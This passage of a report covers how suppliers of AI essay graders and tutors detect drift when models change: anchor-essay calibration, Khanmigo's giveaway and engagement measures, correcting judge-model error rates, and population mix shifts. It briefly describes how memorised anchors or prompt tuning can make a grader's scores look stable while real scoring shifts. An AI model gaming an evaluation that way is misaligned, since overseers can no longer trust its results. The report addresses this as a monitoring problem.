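The school would see scores fall by 93 points even though the students had improved by 40. The anchor essays are fixed, so the 133-point fall in their scores must come from the change in the grader, and adding those points back recovers the students' improvement. A move from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite would instead add 125 points to every class average, and a school might well accept that rise without question.

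In Sunkavalli's simulation, calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced the false decline from 133 points to 0.1 on average. For an individual supplier, the error would be within about 13 points in 95% of cases. A dashboard corrected this way can support a claim that a class improved by 40 points, but not by 5. It should mark the date of the version change so readers can see which scores the supplier has converted.

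### Choosing and maintaining an anchor set

The anchor essays should come from the tool's own students and be scored with its own rubric. When Sunkavalli asked the graders for one overall score instead of five separate ones, some graders' severity shifted by more than half a standard deviation on the same essays. An offset measured under one rubric may therefore be wrong under another.

The anchor set should include ordinary work as well as clear examples of good and bad writing. Half of Zhang and Yang's 48 anchors were proposals chosen as clean or flawed. Their set overstated the shift between the two Gemma versions and understated the shift between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which was 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the larger pool.

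A supplier also needs enough essays in the rare score bands. If hardly any anchor essays have top scores, nobody will notice a change in how the tool treats excellent work, and this becomes more serious if students improve. But choosing essays by the scores the grader first gave them can produce a false shift. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) shows this with a pass/fail example in which the scoring standard never changes. At first, 80% of answers pass. Whenever raters score answers again, 90% of those that passed pass again and 40% of those that failed now pass.

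| Passes in the chosen sample | Passes after re-scoring | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 75% | 0.525 |

A sample with extra fails contains more answers that failed at first only through bad luck. When raters score these answers again, many pass, so the raters seem to have become more lenient. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, the ordinary paired test produced far too many false alarms when the sample contained equal numbers of answers from each score band, but it worked properly when the sample matched the original score distribution.

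Their solution is to compare the later scores with a second set of scores from the first occasion, within each band. This is easy with a model, because the supplier can have the old version score the chosen essays again and use only these new scores as the baseline. Choosing essays by human scores also avoids the problem. The supplier can then include extra essays from rare bands, as the US National Assessment of Educational Progress does, and weight the bands by their usual frequency when calculating the average shift.

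Detecting small shifts requires a large set of essays and frequent re-scoring. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a monitor for a model that rates the output of other AI systems. The monitor regularly re-scored human-rated anchors as new work came in. Partway through, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the rater, which raised scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 new items, the monitor detected the replacement in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring for every five new items, it detected the replacement in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. Li changed the set size and the re-scoring rate together, so the results do not show which mattered more.

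An anchor set also becomes outdated when a school revises its rubric or teachers' expectations change, because the old human scores no longer represent the current standard. Li therefore recommends refreshing the set periodically. The supplier should replace only part of it at a time and have the same model version score both the outgoing and the incoming essays, which links the old results to the new ones. If it replaced every essay in the same week as the model, it could not tell whether lower scores came from a harsher grader or a harder set of essays.

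Secrecy matters because a model may score an essay differently if that essay was in its training data. Scores on the anchor set could then look stable while the scoring of new work shifted. The supplier can cause a similar problem by using anchor essays as examples in the system prompt, or by adjusting the prompt until the anchor scores look right. A sensible precaution is to keep some of the essays out of all development work, never publish them, and send them only through an account whose terms bar the provider from training on them.

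Both of Sunkavalli's essay collections are public, and the English one has been available since 2012. To test for memorisation, he gave the eleven remaining graders the first 150 words of an essay and measured how closely their continuations matched the real text. He repeated this as a control with artificial essays written too recently to be in any grader's training data. None of the 22 combinations of grader and collection showed suspicious overlap. He regards this as weak evidence. A model could also have learned from an essay, or from its published score, without being able to reproduce the text.

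## Measuring tutoring behaviour before and after a model change

Re-scoring works for a grader because its output is a number, and two numbers for the same essay are easy to compare. A tutor's output is a reply in a conversation, and several different replies can be equally good. If a student writes that 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/8, the tutor could ask what the 4 stands for, suggest drawing a cake cut into quarters, or ask whether 3/8 is more or less than 2/4. If a new model suggests drawings more often and asks questions less often, its behaviour has changed, but nobody could mark the change as right or wrong. Suppliers therefore track behaviours they have some reason to connect with learning, and compare how often these occur before and after a model change.

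### What Khan Academy measures

Udeshi and colleagues describe the measures that Khan Academy uses for Khanmigo. Some come directly from the platform's records, and others come from judge models whose ratings the company has checked against those of human experts. In the table, the false-positive rate is how often a judge model flags a behaviour that the experts say is absent, and the miss rate is how often it fails to flag one that they say is present.

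| Measure | What it records | Source | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-item correctness | Whether a student who has used the tutor gets the next question right alone | Platform records | – | – |
| Cognitive engagement | Whether the student reasons actively instead of asking for the answer | Judge model | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Answer-giveaway rate | Whether the tutor reveals the final answer before the student submits an attempt | Judge model | 0.03 | 0.29 |
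| Mathematical errors | Whether the tutor states false mathematics, rejects valid work or accepts invalid work | Judge model | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Reading level | Estimated US school grade needed to read the reply, and its word count | Formula | – | – |
| Conversation length | Number of turns | Platform records | – | – |
| Delay | Median time until the reply starts, and until it is complete | Platform records | – | – |

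The first two are the primary measures, and Khan Academy will not sacrifice them for the others without analysis and justification. The list includes cognitive engagement because of a theory that students learn more when they explain and infer than when they passively receive information.

All of these measures are proxies for learning. Next-item correctness comes closest to measuring learning directly, but it tests the same skill within the same session. Research on AI tutors has the same gap. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) coded 88 studies and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, while only 10 directly measured whether people learned. Only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

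Measuring learning properly takes too long to check a model update. *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Being assigned to the programme raised achievement by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. That is good evidence about the programme as a whole. But Khan Academy ran more than 40 experiments on its tutor in one five-month period, so a two-year trial evaluates a long series of slightly different tutors and cannot show which taught best.

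### A scale for how much help a tutor gives

A tutor can become much more or less forthcoming without ever revealing a final answer. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) rated how forthcoming 14,637 chatbot replies were on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the reply does | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Minimal | Gives no real help, for example by refusing | 2.2% |
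| 1, Prompting | Asks the student to reason or try first | 2.0% |
| 2, Hinting | Points to a relevant concept or the location of an error | 0.3% |
| 3, Explaining | Explains an approach that the student still has to apply | 40.3% |
| 4, Solving | Provides a complete solution that the student can use directly | 55.2% |

Researchers at KAIST in South Korea studied 203 students taking an introductory AI course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Their chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, and its whole system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." The figures therefore cover only one model with no instructions about teaching, which gave an explanation or a solution in more than 95% of its replies.

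This makes the scale useful for detecting drift. A supplier's system prompt should move replies towards the lower levels. If a new model follows that prompt less closely, replies will probably shift back towards explaining and solving, even if the tutor rarely states a final answer. Both measurements must use the same tasks, because the average level ranged from 2.91 on an assignment about search algorithms to 3.58 on one about a data-analysis library.

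A higher level of help is not necessarily worse. The average level of help students received added only 1 to 2 percentage points to the explained variance in their exam results. However, nearly all replies were at the top two levels, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect on learning. A supplier still has to decide how much help its tutor should give, because the scale only describes the tutor's behaviour.

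The judge model that applied the scale, also GPT-4o mini, tended to label complete solutions as explanations. Two of the researchers labelled 300 replies by hand and agreed 95% of the time. The judge's label differed from their final one in 73 cases, and 57 of these were complete solutions that it had labelled as explanations. About a third of the replies it labelled as explanations were solutions, while 7% of those it labelled as solutions were explanations. Applying both proportions to the full set raises the share of solutions from 55% to about 65%. This is a rough estimate because the 300 replies were not a simple random sample, but it means that a supplier could see the share jump by ten percentage points just by switching to a more accurate judge.

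### Three model changes in Khanmigo

Khan Academy has published results for three model replacements in Khanmigo. The table lists the changes that Udeshi and colleagues report as statistically significant, with 95% margins. The changes are relative, so a fall of 96.66% would reduce a giveaway rate of 10% to about 0.3%.

| Component | Replacement | Significant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Main tutor | GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | Giveaways −96.66% (± 4.66); turns per conversation +9.93% (± 2.11) |
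| Math Agent, which checks the mathematics | GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | Next-item correctness +3.41% (± 3.41); cognitive engagement +19.29% (± 12.09); turns −3.54% (± 1.80) |
| Classifier that sorts tutoring requests | GPT-4.1 to GPT-4.1 mini | Cognitive engagement +11.79% (± 8.52); delay before the reply starts −14.40% (± 1.30); requests classed as step-by-step mathematics +19.10% (± 4.90) |

The main tutor changed the most. Khan Academy first compares models without adapting the prompt to the new one, which favours the existing model, yet the new model still almost stopped giving away answers. This change was welcome, but a supplier could just as easily get the opposite result. Even at the cautious end of the estimated range, reversing the replacement would make the tutor give away answers about twelve times as often.

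Next-item correctness did not change significantly for the main tutor. It improved when the Math Agent got the new model, but only just, since the margin of error is as large as the effect. The most visible change in behaviour therefore did not come with the clearest sign of learning.

The third replacement shows that a smaller model can be better for a particular job. The classifier determines what kind of help each request gets in a feature where students bring their own problems. When it identifies step-by-step mathematics, a reasoning model first works out a solution and hints for the tutor to use. The smaller classifier sent more requests to the reasoning model, and students solved at least as large a share of those problems as before.

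If Khanmigo still uses GPT-4.1, Khan Academy will have to repeat these comparisons, because OpenAI is withdrawing GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027.

### Offline tests

Khan Academy tests a change on stored cases before students see it. One set has 794 real tutoring requests, each labelled with the correct classification. Another has 63 conversations that stop just before a reply in which Khanmigo gave away the answer. To find these replies, the company drew a random sample, had a judge model pick out the giveaways, and kept those that a human expert confirmed. The new version writes the next reply in each of these conversations, and a judge model checks whether it gives away the answer.

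Such a set is inexpensive to run, and a supplier can use it even after a provider has changed a model without notice. But the 63 cases are all past failures. As with essays picked by their first scores, some of the original giveaways happened by chance, so a fair comparison requires rerunning the old version. The set also has no cases in which the old tutor behaved well, so a supplier could miss new failures where the old tutor was reliable. A supplier that wants to detect drift should add ordinary conversations.

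Khan Academy's offline scores quickly passed 80%, and its test sets were then too small to measure further gains. With 63 cases and a score of 80%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. The sets also need regular updating as students' behaviour changes, and Khan Academy has to remove personal information from them.

Khan Academy's offline tests cover only one reply at a time, so they cannot measure what the student does next, which both of its primary measures depend on. Simulated students could continue the conversation, but Khan Academy has tried them only in limited contexts. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It compared four collections of tutoring dialogues used for benchmarks with five collections from real deployments, 9,490 chats in all. In the benchmark dialogues, students mostly take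 up the tutor's hints and questions. Real students did so less often and frequently steered the conversation towards their own goals.

In one of the real conversations, a university chatbot kept offering hints until the student demanded the answer, and then revealed it. A test that stopped after the first hint would have given it full marks. Neagu and colleagues add that ignoring a hint isn't always bad for learning, because the student may want something other than what the chatbot offers. A fall in uptake after a model change is therefore a reason to read some conversations, but it doesn't by itself show that the tutor has become worse.

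### Live experiments

Khan Academy therefore uses offline tests mainly to check that a change is fit to show to students, and live experiments to measure its effect. For one to two weeks, the software randomly assigns some conversations to the new version and the rest to the old one. Both versions run in the same weeks with the same kinds of students, so a holiday or a difficult topic affects them equally.

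A comparison without random assignment is much weaker evidence. *TutorTrace* (2026) describes a programming tutor whose new version adds advice to its own prompt based on each student's recent activity. Students were passive in 50.0% of the intervals between questions with the old version and 20.7% with the new one. But 48 students used the old version in a morning session, and 85 others used the new one in the afternoon. *TutorTrace* makes no causal claim, since the afternoon group may have been more active anyway.

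Khan Academy usually assigns each conversation separately to the old or new tutor, so a student may get one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. This provides more independent data, although what a student learns about one version can affect how they use the other. For large interface changes, Khan Academy assigns each student to a single version instead.

Khan Academy adopts a change if the probability of an improvement is above 95% and no guardrail measure, such as the giveaway rate or the rate of mathematical errors, gets worse, according to its blog post. The rule is fairly lenient. In one experiment, giving the tutor a summary of the student's recent attempts raised next-item correctness by 3.37%, with a margin of 3.79%. The interval includes zero, but Khan Academy put the probability of an improvement at 97.5%. A change with no effect would pass the first part of the rule about one time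 in twenty, so 40 such experiments would produce about two false successes.

The GPT-4.1 test of the main tutor used a different rule, "do no harm", under which Khan Academy would adopt the new model if it matched the old one, even if it didn't beat it. This rule makes sense when the old model is about to disappear, but it is easy to misapply. A small experiment rarely finds a significant difference, so almost any model would pass if "no significant harm" were enough. A stricter version sets the largest acceptable loss in advance, for example 2% of next-item correctness, and requires the margin of error to rule out a larger one. A result of 0% ± 3.4% would then fail, because a loss of 3% would still be plausible.

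Few suppliers could measure next-item correctness this precisely, because the margin of 3.79% required 608,000 conversations. Another experiment, with 1.36 million, had a margin of 2.46%. Since margins shrink with the square root of the number of conversations, a supplier with 6,000 would have a margin of about 38% and could not detect any realistic effect on learning. Changes in giveaways can be much larger, so a small supplier has a better chance of detecting them.

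A live experiment is impossible once a provider has redirected an endpoint, because every student then gets the new model. The supplier can then use only the offline cases and conversations it collected beforehand.

### Repeated tests of named models

Few people outside the companies have asked one model the same teaching questions over time. Imura and Boicu (2025) did so for SQL, a language for querying databases, in *Tracking Claude Sonnet 4’s Answers Drift when Explaining Beginner SQL Concepts*. Four high-school students with limited knowledge of SQL first graded six chatbots for accuracy, clarity, wordiness and teaching value. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, with 18.25 points out of 20. The researchers then asked it the same ten questions every three days for two weeks.

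The quality of the answers rose by 1.78%, or about a third of a point on a 20-point rubric, and the model made the same errors every time. Ten questions asked about five times can't distinguish such a small rise from run-to-run variation or slightly more generous grading. The repeated errors are more informative, because they suggest that the model's knowledge of SQL stayed the same. The study is most useful as a model for a simple check that a teacher could run, with several answers to each question on each date.

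Tutoring benchmarks sometimes include successive versions of a model. *CSTutorBench* (2026) tested 11 models as tutors for block-based programming, where children build programs from ready-made pieces. On one measure, the two lowest-scoring models consistently handed over solutions and scored 6%, while Gemma 3 27B and its successor, Gemma 4 31B, both scored 81%. So a new generation does not always bring a change like the one in Khanmigo. But the benchmark has only 17 questions, too few to reliably detect a difference of 20 percentage points.

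*MMTutorBench* (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same images and prompt, and rated their mathematics tutoring on six yes-or-no criteria. A supplier could use this design on its own tasks, but it would need to report each criterion separately, because overall scores can hide large differences. In *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors* (2026), four models' overall scores were within 0.081 of each other, but ChatGPT scored 0.492 for scaffolding (support in gradual steps) and Gemini scored 0.087. A supplier that replaced ChatGPT with Gemini and monitored only the overall score would see little sign of the drop in scaffolding.

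### How a judge model's errors distort a rate

Most of these results depend on judge models, and a judge's mistakes change the rate it reports in a predictable way:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times (1 - \text{miss rate}) + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

Khan Academy's giveaway judge misses 29% of conversations in which the tutor gives away the answer and wrongly flags 3% of the others. If the tutor gives away the answer in 10% of conversations, the observed rate is 0.10 × 0.71 + 0.90 × 0.03, or 9.8%. This is close to the true rate only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A true rate of 1% would appear as 3.7%, and a true rate of 30% as 23.4%.

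The judge therefore makes real changes look smaller. If the true rate halves from 10% to 5%, the observed rate falls only from 9.8% to 6.4%. A supplier would need about 430 conversations per version to detect that change with 80% power if the labels were perfect, but about 1,000 with this judge.

Changes in rare behaviours are even harder to detect. Suppose the tutor makes a mathematical error in 1% of conversations and an update doubles this to 2%. If the judge checking for these errors had the same error rates as Khan Academy's, the observed rate would rise from 5.5% to 6.1%, and about four in five of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. A supplier would need roughly 30,000 conversations per version to detect the change reliably. Khan Academy has that many, and it says that mathematical accuracy held steady through several changes to the Math Agent. The same claim from a small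 supplier with far fewer conversations would be very weak evidence.

The error rates must also refer to the same unit as the rate they correct. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of individual messages, a conversation with ten tutor messages has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A model that keeps students talking longer would then seem to make more mistakes.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

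If a supplier knows its judge's error rates, it can solve the equation for the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which comes from research on medical screening:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{1 - \text{miss rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

For an observed 9.8%, this gives (0.098 − 0.03) / 0.68, or 10%. To estimate the error rates, human experts label a sample of conversations and the judge rates the same ones. Their number limits how precise the corrected rate can be. If $\theta$ is the corrected rate, $p$ the observed rate from $n$ conversations, $f$ the false-positive rate and $r$ the miss rate, the standard error is approximately

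$$\frac{1}{1-r-f}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{N_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{N_1}}$$

where $N_0$ is the number of human-labelled conversations without a giveaway and $N_1$ the number with one. Even with unlimited judge ratings, 100 labelled conversations of each kind would leave a margin of about 4.6 percentage points around the 10%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each kind and then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. Here that would mean about 154 without a giveaway and 46 with one, which reduces the margin to 4.1 points for the same amount of work.

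Khan Academy uses a related method to correct the results of its live experiments for judge error. This may explain why its two accounts seem to disagree. The blog post reports that limiting the Math Agent to the student's own work cut giveaways by 50%, while Udeshi and colleagues report a cut of 85.5% for what seems to be the same change. If the true rate fell from 6.2% to 0.9% (a drop of 85.5%), the uncorrected rate would fall from 7.2% to 3.6% (a drop of 50%). This is only a possibility, because the company has not published the underlying rates.

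Corrected rates near zero need particular care because nearly everything the judge flags is a false positive, so the result depends on knowing the false-positive rate precisely. The margin of error on the 96.66% fall extends past 100%, which is impossible because a tutor can't give away fewer than zero answers. Suppose the observed rate fell from 9.8% to 3.2%. With a false-positive rate of 3% for both models, the corrected rate falls from 10% to 0.3%. But if the false-positive rate is only 2% for the new model, its corrected rate is 1.7%, and giveaways have fallen by 83% instead of 97%.

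An observed defect rate of zero does not mean there are no defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, and its judge model reported no defects in a set where human reviewers confirmed 23. No correction can recover missed defects from a count of zero, so people have to read some of the conversations that the judge has passed.

A judge may also make different mistakes with different tutors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judge models mark two models' answers to biology questions. The first model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates increased the apparent gap to 33 points. The judge was much worse at recognising the first model's wrong answers.

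Fiedler then used a method that starts from the human labels for each model and adjusts them using the judge's marks. With the same judge, this method got the direction right but overstated the lead, estimating it at about 14 to 15 points. That judge barely distinguished right from wrong answers by the first model, and Khan Academy's judges are far better. Still, a supplier that replaces its tutor's model should have experts label some of the new model's conversations too, rather than assume that the old error rates apply.

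### When the judge model changes

A judge model is also a language model, so providers update and withdraw it too. Suppose a supplier moves its giveaway judge to a newer model that misses only 10% of giveaways instead of 29%, with the same false-positive rate. If the true rate is still 10%, the observed rate becomes 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.03, or 11.7%. The dashboard shows giveaways rising by a fifth because the judge has improved, although the tutor has not changed.

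The old correction makes the apparent rise even larger, because entering 11.7% into the formula with the old error rates gives 12.8%. The supplier has to measure the new judge's error rates first. Fiedler points out that this takes little extra work, because the new judge can rate the conversations that experts have already labelled.

The safest procedure is to run both judges on the same conversations for a while. The table continues the example with a new tutor that gives away answers half as often.

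| Conversations | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old tutor, true rate 10% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| New tutor, true rate 5% | 6.4% | 7.4% |

Correcting each judge's figures with its own error rates shows that giveaways truly fell by half. The uncorrected figures from either judge alone show a fall of more than a third. A supplier that replaced the tutor and the judge in the same week would compare 9.8% with 7.4% and conclude that giveaways had fallen by only a quarter. The supplier can fill in the top right cell only if it kept conversations from the old tutor, and the bottom left cell only if it still has access to the old judge.

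That access can end while the judge is still needed. GPT-4o mini, which Lee, Park and colleagues used to apply the assistance scale, is among the models that OpenAI will withdraw in January 2027. After that, anyone comparing a later tutor with their figures will need another judge, which they should first run on the published conversations. A supplier whose tutor and judge both use GPT-4.1 would lose both when that model is withdrawn. It could avoid this by changing the judge a few weeks earlier, while the tutor stays the same.

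When a rate changes unexpectedly, the supplier can have the judge re-rate its human-labelled conversations as an anchor set. If those ratings have shifted, the judge has changed. Li gave a judge of AI assistants' replies a stricter prompt but kept the same underlying model, and most scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale. An edit to the judge's prompt therefore calls for the same checks as a new model.

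If the set of anchors is small and the judge rarely re-rates it, a supplier can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the tutor. In Li's simulations of a larger shift in the judge, the monitor with 50 anchors wrongly attributed the change to the system being judged in 48 of 60 runs, because it raised an alarm about the system before it had enough evidence that the judge had shifted. With 200 anchors and more frequent re-rating, it made this mistake in none of the 60 runs.

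Asking a judge about specific events may also be safer than asking it for an overall score. Zhang and Yang found that Mistral Small 3.2 gave nearly every research proposal the same score, but when they had it list each proposal's defects, the number of defects still distinguished flawed proposals from clean ones. The previous version's lists had not done so. This result comes from one model on one kind of text, but it supports asking a judge questions such as "did the tutor state the final answer?" rather than asking it to rate the teaching from 1 to 10.

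The human labels can drift as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied votes by people who compare two models' replies and can declare both bad. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 unchanged models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.4 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend for other unchanged models reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. Experts who label tutoring conversations may also become stricter as they get used to better tutors. A supplier can check for this by mixing some old conversations, without their dates or earlier labels, into each new batch that the experts label.

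## How changes in students look like changes in the tutor

Most of the measures on a supplier's dashboard, such as next-item correctness and the answer-giveaway rate, depend on students as well as the tutor, so they can change when only the students do. Different students may arrive, the same students may bring different tasks, or a new class much like last year's may use the same help differently. Students may also learn to get around the tutor's rules. In all these cases the tutor would still answer last autumn's messages as it did then, and a supplier that blames the model may rewrite a prompt that was working.

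### Different students and different tasks

Udeshi and colleagues report that Khan Academy's primary measures improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas. They believe this happened because the students using the platform then were more motivated, since teachers require students to use it during term but not in the holidays. This is plausible, but they do not publish the size of the improvement. They also do not compare the same students in both periods, so some students may just have worked harder when they were not required to use the platform.

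Holiday effects could mislead suppliers when OpenAI withdraws GPT-4.1 on 14 January. A supplier that compares the four weeks before that date with the four weeks after would be comparing the old model's Christmas users with the new model's ordinary users, so the new model would look worse even if it taught equally well. Comparing with the same weeks a year earlier removes the holiday effect but introduces a different cohort.

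A change of task can have the same effect as a change of students. *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) describes PeteChat, a university chatbot, before its designers added rules against giving answers. Students tested the chatbot's limits in 13.4% of their messages overall, but in 22.0% of those about debugging homework. That leaves about 9% for exam preparation and a small project. If homework went from a third of all messages to two thirds, the overall rate would rise to about 18% with no change in how students approached any task. (These rates come from only 31 conversations, so they are rough.)

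*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) followed students through a semester of cybersecurity coursework and found that the AI tutor was less useful for harder material. Most courses get harder as they go on, so an unchanged tutor could seem to get worse over each term.

### Correcting for a mix shift

A mix shift is a change in an average caused only by a change in the mix of students or tasks. Suppose students who choose to use a tutor get the next question right 60% of the time, and students whose teachers assign it get the next question right 40% of the time.

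| | Voluntary users | Assigned users | Mix (voluntary/assigned) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 60% | 40% | 20/80 | 44% |
| Holidays | 60% | 40% | 50/50 | 50% |

The average rises by 6 points although neither group has changed. To remove this effect, a supplier can standardise the average, which means weighting the groups by the same fixed shares at every date:

$$R_t = \sum_g w_g\, r_{g,t}$$

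Here $r_{g,t}$ is group $g$'s rate at date $t$, and $w_g$ is its fixed share. With the term-time mix, the holiday average is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40, or 44%, the same as before. With a 50/50 mix, both averages are 50%. Either mix works as long as the supplier keeps using it.

Standardising can also uncover a real decline. Suppose a new model lowers the two rates by 3 points each, to 57% and 37%, just as the mix moves to 50/50. An uncorrected dashboard would show an improvement, because the raw average rises from 44% to 47%. The average standardised to the term-time mix falls from 44% to 41%, which matches the 3-point decline in both groups.

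The method corrects only for groups that the supplier records, so a supplier that doesn't know which students chose to use the tutor can't adjust for that. The result also becomes noisy when a group becomes rare. If only 20 conversations in a holiday week came from assigned users, who still count for 80% of the standardised average, the margin of error for that average would be at least 17 points.

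### The population stability index

Before standardising, a supplier may want a single number for how much the mix has changed. Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current customers still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) define it in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, it is

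$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

where $q_j$ is the original share of category $j$ and $p_j$ is its current share. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. For the move from 20/80 to 50/50, the index is 0.3 × ln(2.5) − 0.3 × ln(0.625), or about 0.42.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis and criticises them for ignoring sample size. The paper simulates how often the index reaches 0.25 with ten equally common categories.

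| Sample size | No change in the population | Population change with a true index of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

A school that sorted 50 students into ten categories would get a false alarm almost a quarter of the time. With 500 students, the index almost never reaches 0.25 in the right-hand column, as expected when the true value is 0.10. But a change of 0.10 can still matter. In the example above, an increase in the share of voluntary users from 20% to 34% gives an index of about 0.10 and raises the average by 2.8 points. In relative terms, that is nearly twice the improvement in next-item correctness that Khan Academy measured when it gave its Math Agent a newer model.

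Potgieter and colleagues propose that the user first decide how large a shift in any category to tolerate, such as 5 percentage points, and then calculate the threshold from that limit, the sample size and the number of categories.

The index has other problems at any threshold. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that it becomes infinite if a category is empty at one of the two dates, as a year group might be in the first week of term. It does not show why the population changed or how the change affects outcomes. It can also be high when two shifts cancel out and leave the average unchanged. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each category. For the move from 20/80 to 50/50, the overlap is 0.2 + 0.5, or 70%, which is much easier to explain to a teacher than an index of 0.42.

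### Similar students who use the tutor differently

Standardising doesn't help if the groups stay the same size but their behaviour changes. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers three successive cohorts on a Python course at a Japanese university. The proportion of beginners stayed fairly constant at about 90%, and the curriculum hardly changed. Requests for the GPT-based assistant to write or complete code made up 42.7% of the students' coded requests in 2023, 7.9% in 2024 and 17.3% in 2025. Requests to check code made up 8.0%, 52.3% and 23.3% in the same years.

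The assistant's replies changed much less. The researchers judged 94.7%, 89.4% and 91.0% of them both correct and helpful in the three years, and students' grades stayed broadly similar. But the share of students who described themselves as highly familiar with generative AI rose from 5.2% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. A supplier that tracked only how often its tool wrote code for students would have seen a fall of four fifths in one year, and might have attributed it to its latest prompt.

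Ma and colleagues acknowledge that model improvements could also have contributed. The 2023 percentages are all multiples of 1/75, which suggests they come from only about 75 requests. Even so, the fall from 42.7% to 7.9% is very large.

Students' requests can also change within an hour. *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026) observed ninth-grade students using a general-purpose chatbot for mathematical modelling. As the session went on, they asked more often for answers or for confirmation that their work was right, but totals for the whole session looked balanced and hid this trend. Students' messages, like a tutor's replies, are therefore best compared at the same point in each session.

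### Five school years of knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing shows how much a frozen model's performance can decline. A knowledge-tracing model uses a student's past answers to predict whether the next one will be right. In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) used data from an online learning platform for the school years 2019–20 to 2023–24. They trained four well-known types of model on one year's data and tested them on later years.

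Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) estimates whether a student has mastered each skill, allowing for lucky guesses and slips. Performance factors analysis (PFA) counts right and wrong answers for each skill. Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) feeds the sequence of answers into a recurrent neural network. Self-attentive knowledge tracing (SAKT) uses attention, which can give weight to any earlier answer. The researchers ran one version of SAKT that tracks skills and another that tracks individual exercises.

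They measured accuracy by AUC, which here is the chance that a model rates a right answer as more likely to be right than a wrong one. The table shows the straight-line trends they fitted.

| Model | Adjustable parameters | AUC in the training year | Fall in AUC per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | 2,012 | 0.842 | 0.010 |
| PFA | 1,208 | 0.729 | 0.015 |
| DKT | 734,026 | 0.743 | 0.020 |
| SAKT, skills | 262,982 | 0.879 | 0.028 |
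| SAKT, exercises | 12,400,658 | 0.921 | 0.049 |

Over the whole period, BKT lost about 0.03, PFA about 0.05 and the exercise version of SAKT about 0.17. The exercise version had been the most accurate model in its training year, but after four years it was less accurate than BKT.

In an earlier, shorter paper, *Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing*, Lee and Heffernan concluded that more complex models decline more. The fuller study qualifies this, because DKT declined more slowly than the skill version of SAKT despite having nearly three times as many parameters. Lee, Frenk and colleagues attribute the difference to attention instead. They suggest that attention picks up long-range patterns, such as how an answer from two months ago relates to today's, and that these patterns stop holding when schools change the curriculum or teach skills in another order. BKT and DKT rely more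 on recent answers.

The researchers did not test this explanation, and it can't fully explain the results. Both versions of SAKT use attention, but the one that tracks exercises declined almost twice as fast. A model that learns about particular exercises may also decline more when teachers assign different ones.

The study also does not show what changed about the students. The share of correct answers fell from 72.8% to 66.0% over the five years. The number of students rose to 437,500 in 2020–21, during the pandemic, and then fell to 50,896 by the last year. The drop in correct answers could therefore reflect different students, different ways of learning, or changes to the platform. Researchers call a change in how inputs relate to outcomes "concept drift", which is a change in the world rather than in the tool.

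A tutor's prompt may include predictions of a student's performance, as Eedi's did. If those predictions became less accurate, the tutor would adapt its teaching to the wrong level. Lee, Frenk and colleagues suggest that deeper models may suit platforms that refit them every two or three years. But the performance of the exercise version of SAKT fell most sharply in the first year after training, which supports refitting it every year.

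### Students who work around the tutor

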